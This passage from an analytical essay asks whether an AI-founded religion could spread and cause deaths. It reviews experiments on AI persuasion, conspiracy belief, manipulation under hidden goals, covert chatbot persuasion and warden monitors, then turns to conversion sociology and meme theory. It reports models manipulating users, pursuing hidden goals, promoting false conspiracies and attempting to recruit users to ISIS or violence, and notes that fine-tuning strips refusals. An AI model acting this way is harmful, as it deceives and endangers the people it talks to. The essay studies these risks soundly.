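| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about a point, which could have been due to chance.

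The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' writing speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much text it can produce. I expect that advantage to shrink in speech, because people can't listen that fast, but the experiments used only text.

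In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a British firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objected that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about larger ones.

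AI also has a smaller advantage when it cannot hold a conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared short AI-written and human-written charity appeals that looked like social media posts. Participants could donate from a ten-cent bonus, and the AI-written posts drew slightly more money.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months. A single good argument evidently isn't enough to keep a convert, so a religion would need some way to keep people coming back.

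### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and others had already studied what makes a model persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It drew on 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part, described tests of 19 models on more than 700 political issues in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

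*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises the main results. A conversation moved opinions by about ten points on average, and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion and a simple instruction to fill the conversation with facts both mattered more. Tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect, which weakens one part of the case for AI mind control, the idea that a machine could study each person and find the words that work on them. The researchers also found that, with the right training, small, widely available models could become as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. Spiralism was cut back when a company withdrew its chatbot, but a company could not withdraw a model that a preacher ran on their own computer.

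The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, as Hackenburg explained in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*. Milmo (2025), in *AI sways political opinions using false facts*, reported that the most persuasive models gave "substantial" amounts of inaccurate information. The 2026 experiments with debaters suggest that audiences don't notice inaccuracies. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far it moved people than the number of accurate claims. People who had heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

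It is unclear how well this would work for religion. A model can produce dozens of figures about rail fares, but it has few facts to support a claim that the user has lived before, unless it invents them. People also adopt religious beliefs for comfort or company, which these experiments did not try to provide.

### Arguing people out of false beliefs, and into them

The same ability can work against a dangerous creed. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. This surprised many researchers, because conspiracy believers are reputed to be immune to evidence. Similar experiments have since replicated the effect several times. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and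 colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about current events.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, and it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

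On average, then, truth had no clear advantage, but it did better in two other respects. Of the people the chatbot argued out of a theory, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Debunking also had a large effect on what participants wrote in mock social media posts, while promoting the theory had little. This second result matters for a creed that has to spread, because it needs converts who will promote it to others.

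The new beliefs were also easy to undo. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and dropped to 10% after the correction. Someone whose belief changes this much in one sitting probably never held it the way a member of a sect holds a doctrine.

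Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote the theories. Both safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and corrections help only people who are willing to hear them.

### Whether a change of mind leads to action

Whether a belief system kills people depends more on what its followers do than on what they say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. After a conversation of about seven minutes, British adults could add their name and email address to a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare.

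In the first study, which had 8,000 responses, people who discussed the petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked about something neutral. They also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition. In the second study, which had 9,950 responses, the effect on signing was 19.7 percentage points. These effects are at least as large as many that researchers have measured for face-to-face canvassing.

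Attitude change did not predict action. The first study compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The versions that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlations were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18). Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Other strategies, such as helping people plan how they would act or starting with small commitments and building up, worked nearly as well.

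I wouldn't conclude from this that belief and action are unrelated. The comparison is between versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. It also covers only eight strategies, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 for standard tests to distinguish it from chance.

The change in attitudes came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI may therefore be more useful for getting existing believers to act than for winning new ones. If that also holds for violence, the main concern is people who already half accept a violent doctrine, and an existing extremist movement has more to gain from AI than a new religion does.

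Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It defined manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In others, they let it choose its method but told it not to deceive. The control group read cards slanted in the same direction, so the comparison showed what conversation added to one-sided information.

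The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and choices changed, including choices about real money. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. But more frequent manipulation did not consistently produce larger changes, and results differed between topics and countries. A company that only counts manipulative phrases in transcripts could therefore misjudge how dangerous a model is. The study also could not test whether a model can cause people serious harm, because it would be unethical to expose participants to that harm.

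### What happens outside paid experiments

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month, during which trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

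Eight weeks of hints moved participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot, which other participants had at the end of the study, moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the hints would have shifted the vote by around one percentage point and the open argument by 21.

The biased chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, which partly explains its small effect. After five weeks only a third of the people using it had seen it mention basic income, and the figure reached only 60% even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But passing remarks also had little effect on the people who saw them. If the entire effect came from that 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of one open argument.

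This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly convert users who ask its chatbot for help with unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. It is weaker evidence about creeds such as Spiralism, or products such as The Architect, a spiritual chatbot that users ask about past lives, because people who consult a chatbot about spiritual matters bring up the subject themselves.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI had changed votes in the 2026 American midterm elections. In one campaign that sent chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of getting people's attention, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but far from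 the nearly free mass conversion that some people fear. These findings fit the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's argument that mass persuasion mostly fails.

Elections may be the wrong comparison for a sect, however. The campaign's figures imply that between 1,700 and 3,400 of every million people it targeted talked to a chatbot for at least an hour. That is too few to help a candidate much, but the Peoples Temple had only about 900 people at Jonestown. Most of those who stay for an hour will be bored, curious or toying with the chatbot, so at best they are possible recruits.

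In one field test, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The study caused an outcry and the researchers abandoned it. Linch argues that its lack of ethics makes it more realistic, since anyone who uses AI for serious harm will lie too. Even so, he puts current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and inventing ideologies.

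### Refusals and wardens

A model can only talk people into violence if it complies with an instruction to try. Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR AI, a research nonprofit, tested whether models comply in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). They told models to persuade a user of 600 claims, ranging from harmless opinions about cake to the claim that the user should kidnap people for ransom. Another AI played the user, so nobody was at risk, and a third model judged whether each message tried to persuade.

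Many models complied with requests they should have refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recruit the user to ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench. GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time on plainly harmful topics. After a little extra training to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused, even when the topic was mass murder. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the worst cases.

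The test used models from mid-2025, and companies have since improved on them. After FAR AI reported the problem, Google reduced Gemini 2.5's willingness to attempt persuasion on extreme topics by more than 50 percentage points. The test also measures only whether a model tries to persuade, so it doesn't show how many real people would have been persuaded. Its more lasting finding is that a person with access to a model's training can easily remove the refusals.

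Another defence is to have a second AI watch the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests, and it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time when the person had no protection. Some participants had a "warden", a separate model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything. With a warden, the AI achieved its hidden goal 30.4% of the time. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched, which is encouraging if the most capable systems turn out to be hard to supervise.

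The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as a trick. The protection was weakest in the hiring task, where the improvement could have been due to chance.

Wardens seem well suited to protecting people from fraud, because victims want to know when they are being deceived. They seem much less useful against a religion, because a believer who thinks the chatbot is a prophet has little reason to install a critic of it, and will probably switch the critic off if the chatbot says to. A company could build a warden into its own product, but that warden would protect users only from models the company already controls.

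### From signing a petition to killing or dying

The acts in these experiments demanded little of people, such as giving away part of a bonus of a few pounds at most, or signing a petition with a name and email address. People often do such things to be agreeable, or because refusing would take more thought. Fear, conscience, family ties and the law hold people back from killing or dying, and the measured effects don't show how well an argument works against those. The most important factor missing from the research is how much a person stands to lose by acting, and that factor favours the sceptics.

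But mass death would not require the average person to change. Suppose willingness to kill for a cause follows a bell curve, and one adult in a million is already willing enough to act. If a conversation raised everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, the amount by which the open argument about basic income shifted views on that issue, between five and six in a million would be willing enough. With the covert version's shift of 0.034, the figure would be about 1.2 in a million. A small average shift can therefore multiply a very rare act, and an experiment on a few thousand people would not detect the increase.

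This calculation assumes that willingness to kill shifts in the same way as an opinion about welfare payments, which favors a higher estimate of the danger. Nobody knows whether that assumption is true, and many people may have no point at which they would kill. A billion people would also have to complete the conversation to produce about 4,600 extra killers, and a well-guarded model would refuse to hold it. The calculation gives more reason to worry about scattered attacks than about a movement.

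Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into violence, so some experiment on AI agents instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one set of AI agents tried to make another set more extreme. The targets' responses expressed more willingness to go to war, and after about ten turns they expressed slightly more support for violent protest than a control group's did. This may matter for the safety of AI agents, but it is poor evidence about people, because a language model risks nothing by expressing a willingness to go to war.

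Experiments also haven't tested months of close contact. Most study a single conversation, a limitation that *Talk2AI* (2026) criticised when it published a set of conversations in which people discussed the same topic over four weeks. In the longest follow-ups, opinions mostly drifted back towards where they started, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot's effect grew from week to week. But that chatbot was a general assistant that mentioned the cause it was promoting a few times at most. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend a year with an affectionate AI companion that expresses strong views, which is the case Barnes thought most dangerous in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Longer-term evidence on ordinary chatbots is starting to support the sceptics, but the effect of long-term contact with companions is still unknown, and I think that uncertainty favours the worried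 side.

A little evidence suggests that moral views can stay changed for at least a couple of weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that moral judgements were still different 14 to 16 days after a short chat. Only 47 people, most of them young, completed that follow-up, which measured judgements rather than conduct.

The experiments also leave out isolation, and this clearly strengthens the case for worry, because participants close the browser and go back to friends, news and other chatbots, any of which can correct what they heard. In the conspiracy experiments, one correction was enough to wipe out the new beliefs. Someone who talks only to the chatbot gets no such correction. However, a chatbot can only encourage someone to withdraw from other people. It cannot lock them in or take away their passport.

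It is harder to say which side group pressure supports. Participants in the experiments argue alone with a stranger. They have no fellow believers to impress, no marriage or job inside the group, and nobody who will punish them for leaving. The experiments therefore probably understate what a movement could do with AI, and a human leader who has both a congregation and a persuasive model could achieve more than the measured effects suggest. For a chatbot acting alone, the lack of a group supports the sceptics, because its followers would have to build one themselves, and in most cases so far they have hardly met.

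## How new religions gain and lose members

People who join a new religion have usually befriended a member first, and many leave within a few years. Sociologists learned this by observing recruitment in person in the 1960s and 1970s. Their findings help explain why even very successful religions took centuries to reach tens of millions of people, and are a rough standard for judging how fast an AI-founded religion could grow.

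### Stark's arithmetic for early Christianity

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the American sociologist Rodney Stark argued that steady growth was enough to make Christians a large part of the Roman Empire's population. Earlier writers had assumed that this required mass conversions, perhaps set off by miracles. Stark started with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and assumed that their number grew by 40% each decade. Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome whose work Ehrman discusses in *Were Christians Statistically Insignificant in the First 200 Years*, preferred to express this rate as 3.4% a year.

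| Year (AD) | Christians, at 40% growth a decade |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 218,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million |
| 350 | 34 million |

Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, estimates that the Roman Empire had about 60 million inhabitants. Stark's growth curve would then mean that about one in 275 was Christian in AD 200 and more than half were by 350.

The starting figure is a guess, since the first Christians left little evidence, and the Book of Acts describes thousands of converts almost at once. The estimated growth rate is not very sensitive to this figure. Growth of 40% a decade doubles a population in about 21 years, so starting with 2,000 believers instead of 1,000 would only move the growth curve two decades earlier. If there were 10,000 Christians in AD 40 and still six million in 300, the rate would be 28% a decade.

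The smoothness of the curve is harder to defend. Stark calculated his rate from a guess at the starting number and a tentative estimate of the final one, and a steady rate can connect any two such numbers. His arithmetic therefore shows only that Christianity could have grown without mass conversions. The steady rate is especially doubtful after AD 300, when his curve adds over four-fifths of the 34 million Christians. The emperor Constantine began to favour the church in 312, so imperial patronage may have produced much of that gain.

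One partial check on Stark's curve comes from a separate reconstruction of Christian growth in Egypt by the classicist Roger Bagnall. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, recounts that a colleague later pointed Stark to it, and Stark found that it fitted his curve fairly well. Ehrman thinks Stark knew too little about the ancient world and says scholars received Stark's book poorly, but he finds the calculations its most interesting part.

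Stark thought growth of 40% a decade was plausible because the Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, grew at about that rate from 1880 to 1980. A reader commenting on Ehrman's *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* objected that the American population was growing by 3% to 4% a year when the Mormon church began, so births alone might explain the church's growth. The objection is fair for the early decades, but the US population grew about 4.5-fold between 1880 and 1980, while growth of 40% a decade is 29-fold over a century. Even very large families would be unlikely to produce that much growth without converts.

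Growth can also exceed 40%. ChinaSource suggested in its review of Stark's book that Chinese Christianity had grown faster than the normal rate in his model, and had spread first in the countryside, whereas he expected it to spread first in cities.

### Conversion through friends

Stark had observed recruitment firsthand long before he wrote about Rome. Lofland and Stark (1965), *Becoming a World-Saver*, described the first American followers of a Korean messiah. The paper disguised the names, but the group was the Unification Church, whose members the press later called "Moonies" after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. Its missionary reached a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The first to adopt the missionary's views was a housewife, followed by two of her neighbours, then the husband of one of them, then a friend he worked with.

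These people grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine strange. When the missionary first met the group in Korea, she too moved in with it before she could accept its message intellectually. Lofland and Stark concluded that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

Lofland and Stark's full model has seven conditions. A convert had to be under lasting strain, look to religion for answers, find the established churches inadequate, and have reached a turning point such as a failed business or a move to a new town. The convert then had to form a bond with a member, have no outside friend or relative close enough to intervene, and spend a great deal of time with the group. People who met every condition but the last became what they called verbal converts, who sincerely professed the creed but did nothing for it. Total converts gave it their time,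 wages and labour, so their number is the one that matters in judging whether a religion could kill people.

The Lofland-Stark model of conversion is based on full information about 15 converts to one small group, and studies of other groups have not supported most of it. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, found little support for the model as a whole among American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and judged only two of the model's conditions necessary, a bond with members and intensive contact with them.

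A small American study comes closest to separating friendship from belief. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed 104 people through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops, testing them at several points. After the first two days, 71% left. The 9% who eventually joined, only about nine people, accepted the church's teachings no more than the late dropouts did, but they had weaker personal ties outside the church.

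Doctrine also helps attract members. Barker (2018) argued in *The Unification Church* that outsiders had overlooked how many young people the religious teaching itself attracted. Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, had by then studied the movement for over four decades.

### Barker's workshops and the dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s many parents could not understand why a well-educated son or daughter would sell flowers in the street for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church and marry a stranger he chose. Campaigners told them that the church brainwashed its members with techniques that hardly anyone could resist or recover from. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" large sums to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith.

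To test the claim, Barker followed over 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later. All the guests had already agreed to give up a weekend, so the proportion who joined among everyone the recruiters stopped in the street must have been far lower.

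Workshop hosts pressured guests by never leaving them alone, showering them with affection and withholding important facts about the church. Sexton notes that 18% of American members admitted they had not realised whose church they were joining until afterwards. Barker nonetheless concluded that joining was much closer to a rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing.

Her critics replied that 4% is a lot. About 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and they went home to their jobs, whereas the Unification Church was getting full-time missionaries. Critics also pointed out that a camp at Boonville in California used a more systematic method than the British centres, so the London figure may understate how effective the church could be. Some sociologists came to think that the idea of brainwashing better explains why people stay than why they join.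 Members who have given up a career, savings and old friends have a lot to lose by leaving, even if they joined freely.

The evidence is clearly against the existence of a technique that works on almost anyone. It does not rule out strong pressure on the minority who stay, and a high dropout rate may make that minority more extreme because the doubters have left. Force from outside can have a similar effect. Barker found that people whose parents had them kidnapped often returned to the movement more fanatical, although most would probably have left if their parents had waited.

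### Births, rulers and why most movements stay small

A religion can also grow without persuading any adults. If every couple in a sect has four children who survive and stay, the sect doubles each generation, or grows about 26% a decade if a generation is 30 years. By contrast, the Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

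Rulers and armies can bring whole populations into a religion. Arab armies put much of the Middle East under Muslim rule within a century, though most of the inhabitants took far longer to convert. The Taiping movement grew very quickly while it was fighting a war. At first, an AI-founded religion would have no children being raised in it and no state or army behind it, so it would depend on converts.

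Replacing converts who leave takes a lot of recruiting. If 60% of joiners leave within two years, as in London, a movement loses about 37% of its members a year. To grow by Stark's 3.4% a year, a group of 100 would need about 40 recruits annually. If one workshop guest in ten joins, that means persuading about 400 people to attend. Established groups need fewer recruits because long-standing members leave less often than new ones, but they also lose members' children. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the Unification Church had left.

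Recruiting through friends is limited because converts run out of friends to ask. A group can hold its members more tightly by cutting them off from outsiders. Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment* describes how the Hare Krishna movement expected converts to give up the company of anyone who was not a devotee. But this rule also cuts members off from the people they might have converted. That is a problem for a deadly creed, which needs tight control to get members to die or kill, but also needs friendships with outsiders to become large.

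The Unification Church's rapid early growth in America did not last. Its following there rose from about 20 in mid-1963 to more than 150 by the end of 1964, a sevenfold increase in 18 months. At that rate it would have converted the whole country before 1980, but it had perhaps a couple of hundred members in the West by the end of the 1960s. According to Sexton, it had about 2,000 full-time members in America in 1984, which implies average growth of 14% a year since the end of 1964. By one estimate, the number had reached only 3,000 by 1997.

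The public thought the church was far bigger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, many indignant listeners complained to the station, because they kept seeing members on busy shopping streets. A creed whose followers post online all day could easily seem bigger than it is, too.

### From 10,000 followers to 10 million

A creed with 10,000 adherents, roughly the estimated peak of Spiralism, would have to grow 1,000-fold to reach 10 million. If it grows by a fraction *r* in each period, this takes log 1,000 divided by log (1 + *r*) periods.

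| Growth rate | Time from 10,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|
| 40% a decade | about 205 years |
| 40% a year | about 20 years |
| Doubling every month | about ten months |

Starting with 100,000 adherents would cut each of these times by only a third, so the growth rate matters far more than the starting size. The fastest rate also cannot last, because ten more months of doubling would take the creed from 10 million adherents to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

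All three rows assume compound growth, in which each convert helps bring in others. But people usually got Spiralism directly from ChatGPT, so the number of new believers depended on how many people used the chatbot rather than on how many Spiralists there already were. A creed like that can grow very fast for a few months, as Spiralism must have done in the spring of 2025, but its size then levels off at the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay.

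*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in early 2026. If a chatbot converted one in a million of that many users every week, about 47,000 people would join each year. If members stayed for two years on average, membership would level off at around 94,000. To maintain 10 million members with the same average stay, the chatbot would have to convert one in 180 users each year.

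### What people ask chatbots about religion

So far people mostly use chatbots to practise the religion they already have. OpenAI found that ChatGPT gets 70 million requests about religion a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity (The Christian Post, *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly*, 2026). Requests rose around Ramadan and Easter, as one would expect from people who already follow a religion. About 22 million a week were about studying religious texts, and about 16 million were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. A new religion would probably find potential converts among the people making this last kind of request, though asking for guidance is far short of converting.

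The figures can't show whether any new creed is growing. Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism account for another 7% of requests, which leaves about 14%, or nearly ten million a week, for everything else, and that could include a creed with a million followers. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths.

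Ordinary chatbots also rarely bring up religion. A consortium of faith-based universities put 150 personal and ethical questions to 27 models. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported that the models mentioned religion in 16% of answers about grief and 5% of answers about ethics, while 59% of people thought religion was relevant to grief and 45% thought it was relevant to ethics.

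Existing faith may not protect people when a chatbot turns mystical, as GPT-4o did. Zheng and colleagues found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, partly because they saw it as an authority but more because they tended to seek moral guidance from many sources. Someone who asks a chatbot, a pastor and a sister the same question has a fairly good chance of noticing when the chatbot goes wrong. The Christian Post cites a Barna Group survey in which nearly half of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. They still wanted their pastors' guidance on how to use it, but only about 12% of pastors felt ready to give any.

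### Which rate AI could produce

A companion chatbot can supply some of what converts used to get from friends, and it is available at any hour. The people most likely to rely on it are probably those with few close ties, who were also the most likely to join in Galanter's study. It is uncertain how many people use AI this way. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* described a 2025 OpenAI study in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. But the total number of conversations is enormous, and the figure excludes apps sold specifically as companions.

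Few people want to spend a weekend hearing about a new messiah, which limits how much the low cost of AI conversations would help a movement recruit. The Unification Church needed several members to look after one weekend's guests, while an AI could host a million such weekends at once. But at Barker's rate of 4%, 250 million people would have to accept the invitation for a movement to end up with 10 million lasting members.

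The chatbot also has no ties to the convert's neighbours. In the Pacific Northwest, one housewife led to four more converts because her friends knew each other and could join together. A person alone with a chatbot has to do that recruiting, and most Spiralists were bad at it. No one asks a lapsed Spiralist why they stopped posting, either. About half of Lopez's accounts went quiet within a year of the creed's appearance. If Barker's joiners left at a steady rate, 63% would still have been members after one year, even though they worked full time for the church, which is much harder than posting on Reddit.

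Monthly doubling of membership therefore looks plausible only for loosely attached followers, and only for a few months after a popular model starts producing the creed. Growth of 40% a decade is possible without any AI. Growth of 40% a year for two decades is harder to judge, since it is nearly three times the rate the Unification Church averaged in America with full-time recruiters. A chatbot alone seems unlikely to achieve this. A human church might, if it used AI to talk patiently with each newcomer and had its own members provide companionship, but no movement has tried this long enough to show what growth rate it could sustain.

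## Whether beliefs evolve like parasites, and what that predicts about harm

A creed that kills its followers is harder to sustain, because it has to replace the dead as well as the members who leave. Parasites face the same difficulty, since most need a living host to spread, yet some deadly diseases have lasted for centuries. Biologists can explain this mathematically, but whether their explanation also works for beliefs depends partly on a long dispute about whether ideas evolve at all.

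### Memes and mind viruses

The British biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). *Dawkins, memes, God, faith and altruism* (2012) reprints the passage, which gives tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots as examples. Dawkins proposed that natural selection works on memes much as it works on genes. Ideas vary, people copy some versions more than others, and those versions become common. An idea can become common this way without being true or useful to anyone.

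Dawkins (1991) applied this to religion in *Viruses of the Mind*. A virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and carry out the instructions in it, as cells do with DNA and computers do with programs. He argued that brains do both fairly well. Children are especially open to such copying because they have to absorb a language and culture quickly and can't check most of what adults tell them. Beliefs that protect one another also spread together. For example, someone who thinks it virtuous to believe without evidence will be slow to question the rest of the creed. According to The Skeptic's *Notions of belief* (2026), he made the same case in a London lecture in November 1992, using childhood crazes for yo-yos and hula hoops as a comparison.

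Two other writers did much to promote the idea in the 1990s. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who benefits from a custom that looks designed. The custom might benefit the people who follow it, their group or their rulers, but it might also benefit nobody and persist because it is good at getting people to repeat it. The psychologist Susan Blackmore asked why God was such a successful meme. In *Darwin and Humanity*, she argued that the bare idea of a loving creator would probably not last long, because its flaws are so obvious, and that viral memes need tricks to get people to pass them on.

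### Objections to memes, and a narrower version

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy ideas. A listener hears a few words and builds an idea from them, using what they already know, so two people can leave the same sermon with different beliefs. A story may stay recognisable through a hundred retellings because human minds tend to rebuild it in the same way. A cell, by contrast, copies a DNA sequence letter by letter, whatever the sequence does. If Sperber is right, memes may not form stable lineages for selection to act on.

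Another anthropologist, Pascal Boyer, also explained belief by how the mind works. In *Religion Explained* he compared ideas to colds, which people catch only because they have airways that suit the virus. Explaining why people believe in gods therefore requires studying which ideas people find easy to remember and use. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier adds that people are choosy about what they accept, and that they often take up a wild rumour because it justifies something they already wanted to do. A mob that believes a slander about its neighbours may have wanted their property before anyone invented the slander. In that case, debunking the slander would not have prevented the attack, because believing it was not the cause.

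In *Parasites of the Mind*, the philosopher Boudry and the historian Hofhuis (2018) conceded a good deal in reply. They rejected "panmemetics", the view that culture consists entirely of selfish memes. They also refused to call a belief a parasite merely because it is bad for survival or reproduction, since people may have good reasons for a way of life that leaves them with fewer children. They took their standard from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who had asked how a cultural item could ever acquire a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who hold it. They argued that certain systems of false belief have done so, and their main example was the European witch hunts. *Comment on Boudry* (2018) defends a similarly modest position, that memetics is a viewpoint historians and psychologists can use now and then rather than a science of its own.

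This narrower version can answer much of Sperber's objection. Selection can work with imperfect copies, as long as versions differ in how well they spread and those differences mostly carry over to the next person. Writing makes this easier because text can be copied exactly, as when a Spiralist pastes a seed prompt into a forum. The themes of Spiralism fit Sperber's account better, though, because the small Google model that Lopez tested must have rebuilt them from older material rather than copied them from Spiralists.

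### The trade-off between spreading and killing

Natural selection can favour a more harmful parasite if the harm goes along with faster spread. For example, a virus that multiplies quickly inside the body is more likely to infect other people and also more likely to kill its host. Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in the long run, because a parasite that damages its host uses up what it lives on. *Beyond R0 maximisation* (Lion, 2018) describes how newer theories challenged that expectation.

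Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, reviewed the theory and the evidence for it. The usual measure of a parasite's success is *R*0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when almost everyone else can still catch the disease. It equals the rate at which the host infects others multiplied by the average length of the infection:

*R*0 = β(α) / (μ + γ + α)

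Each symbol has a rough counterpart for beliefs.

| Symbol | For a parasite | For a creed |
|---|---|---|
| β | Rate at which a host infects others | Rate at which a believer wins converts |
| α | Added death rate from the infection (virulence) | Added death rate from following the creed |
| μ | Ordinary death rate | Ordinary death rate |
| γ | Recovery rate | Rate at which believers leave the faith |
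| *R*0 | New infections per host | Converts per believer |

A creed that depends on its believers to recruit will grow if *R*0 is above one and shrink if it is below. The expression β(α) means that transmission depends on virulence, which creates a trade-off. A higher α shortens the infection, which lowers *R*0, but it may also raise β, which would increase it.

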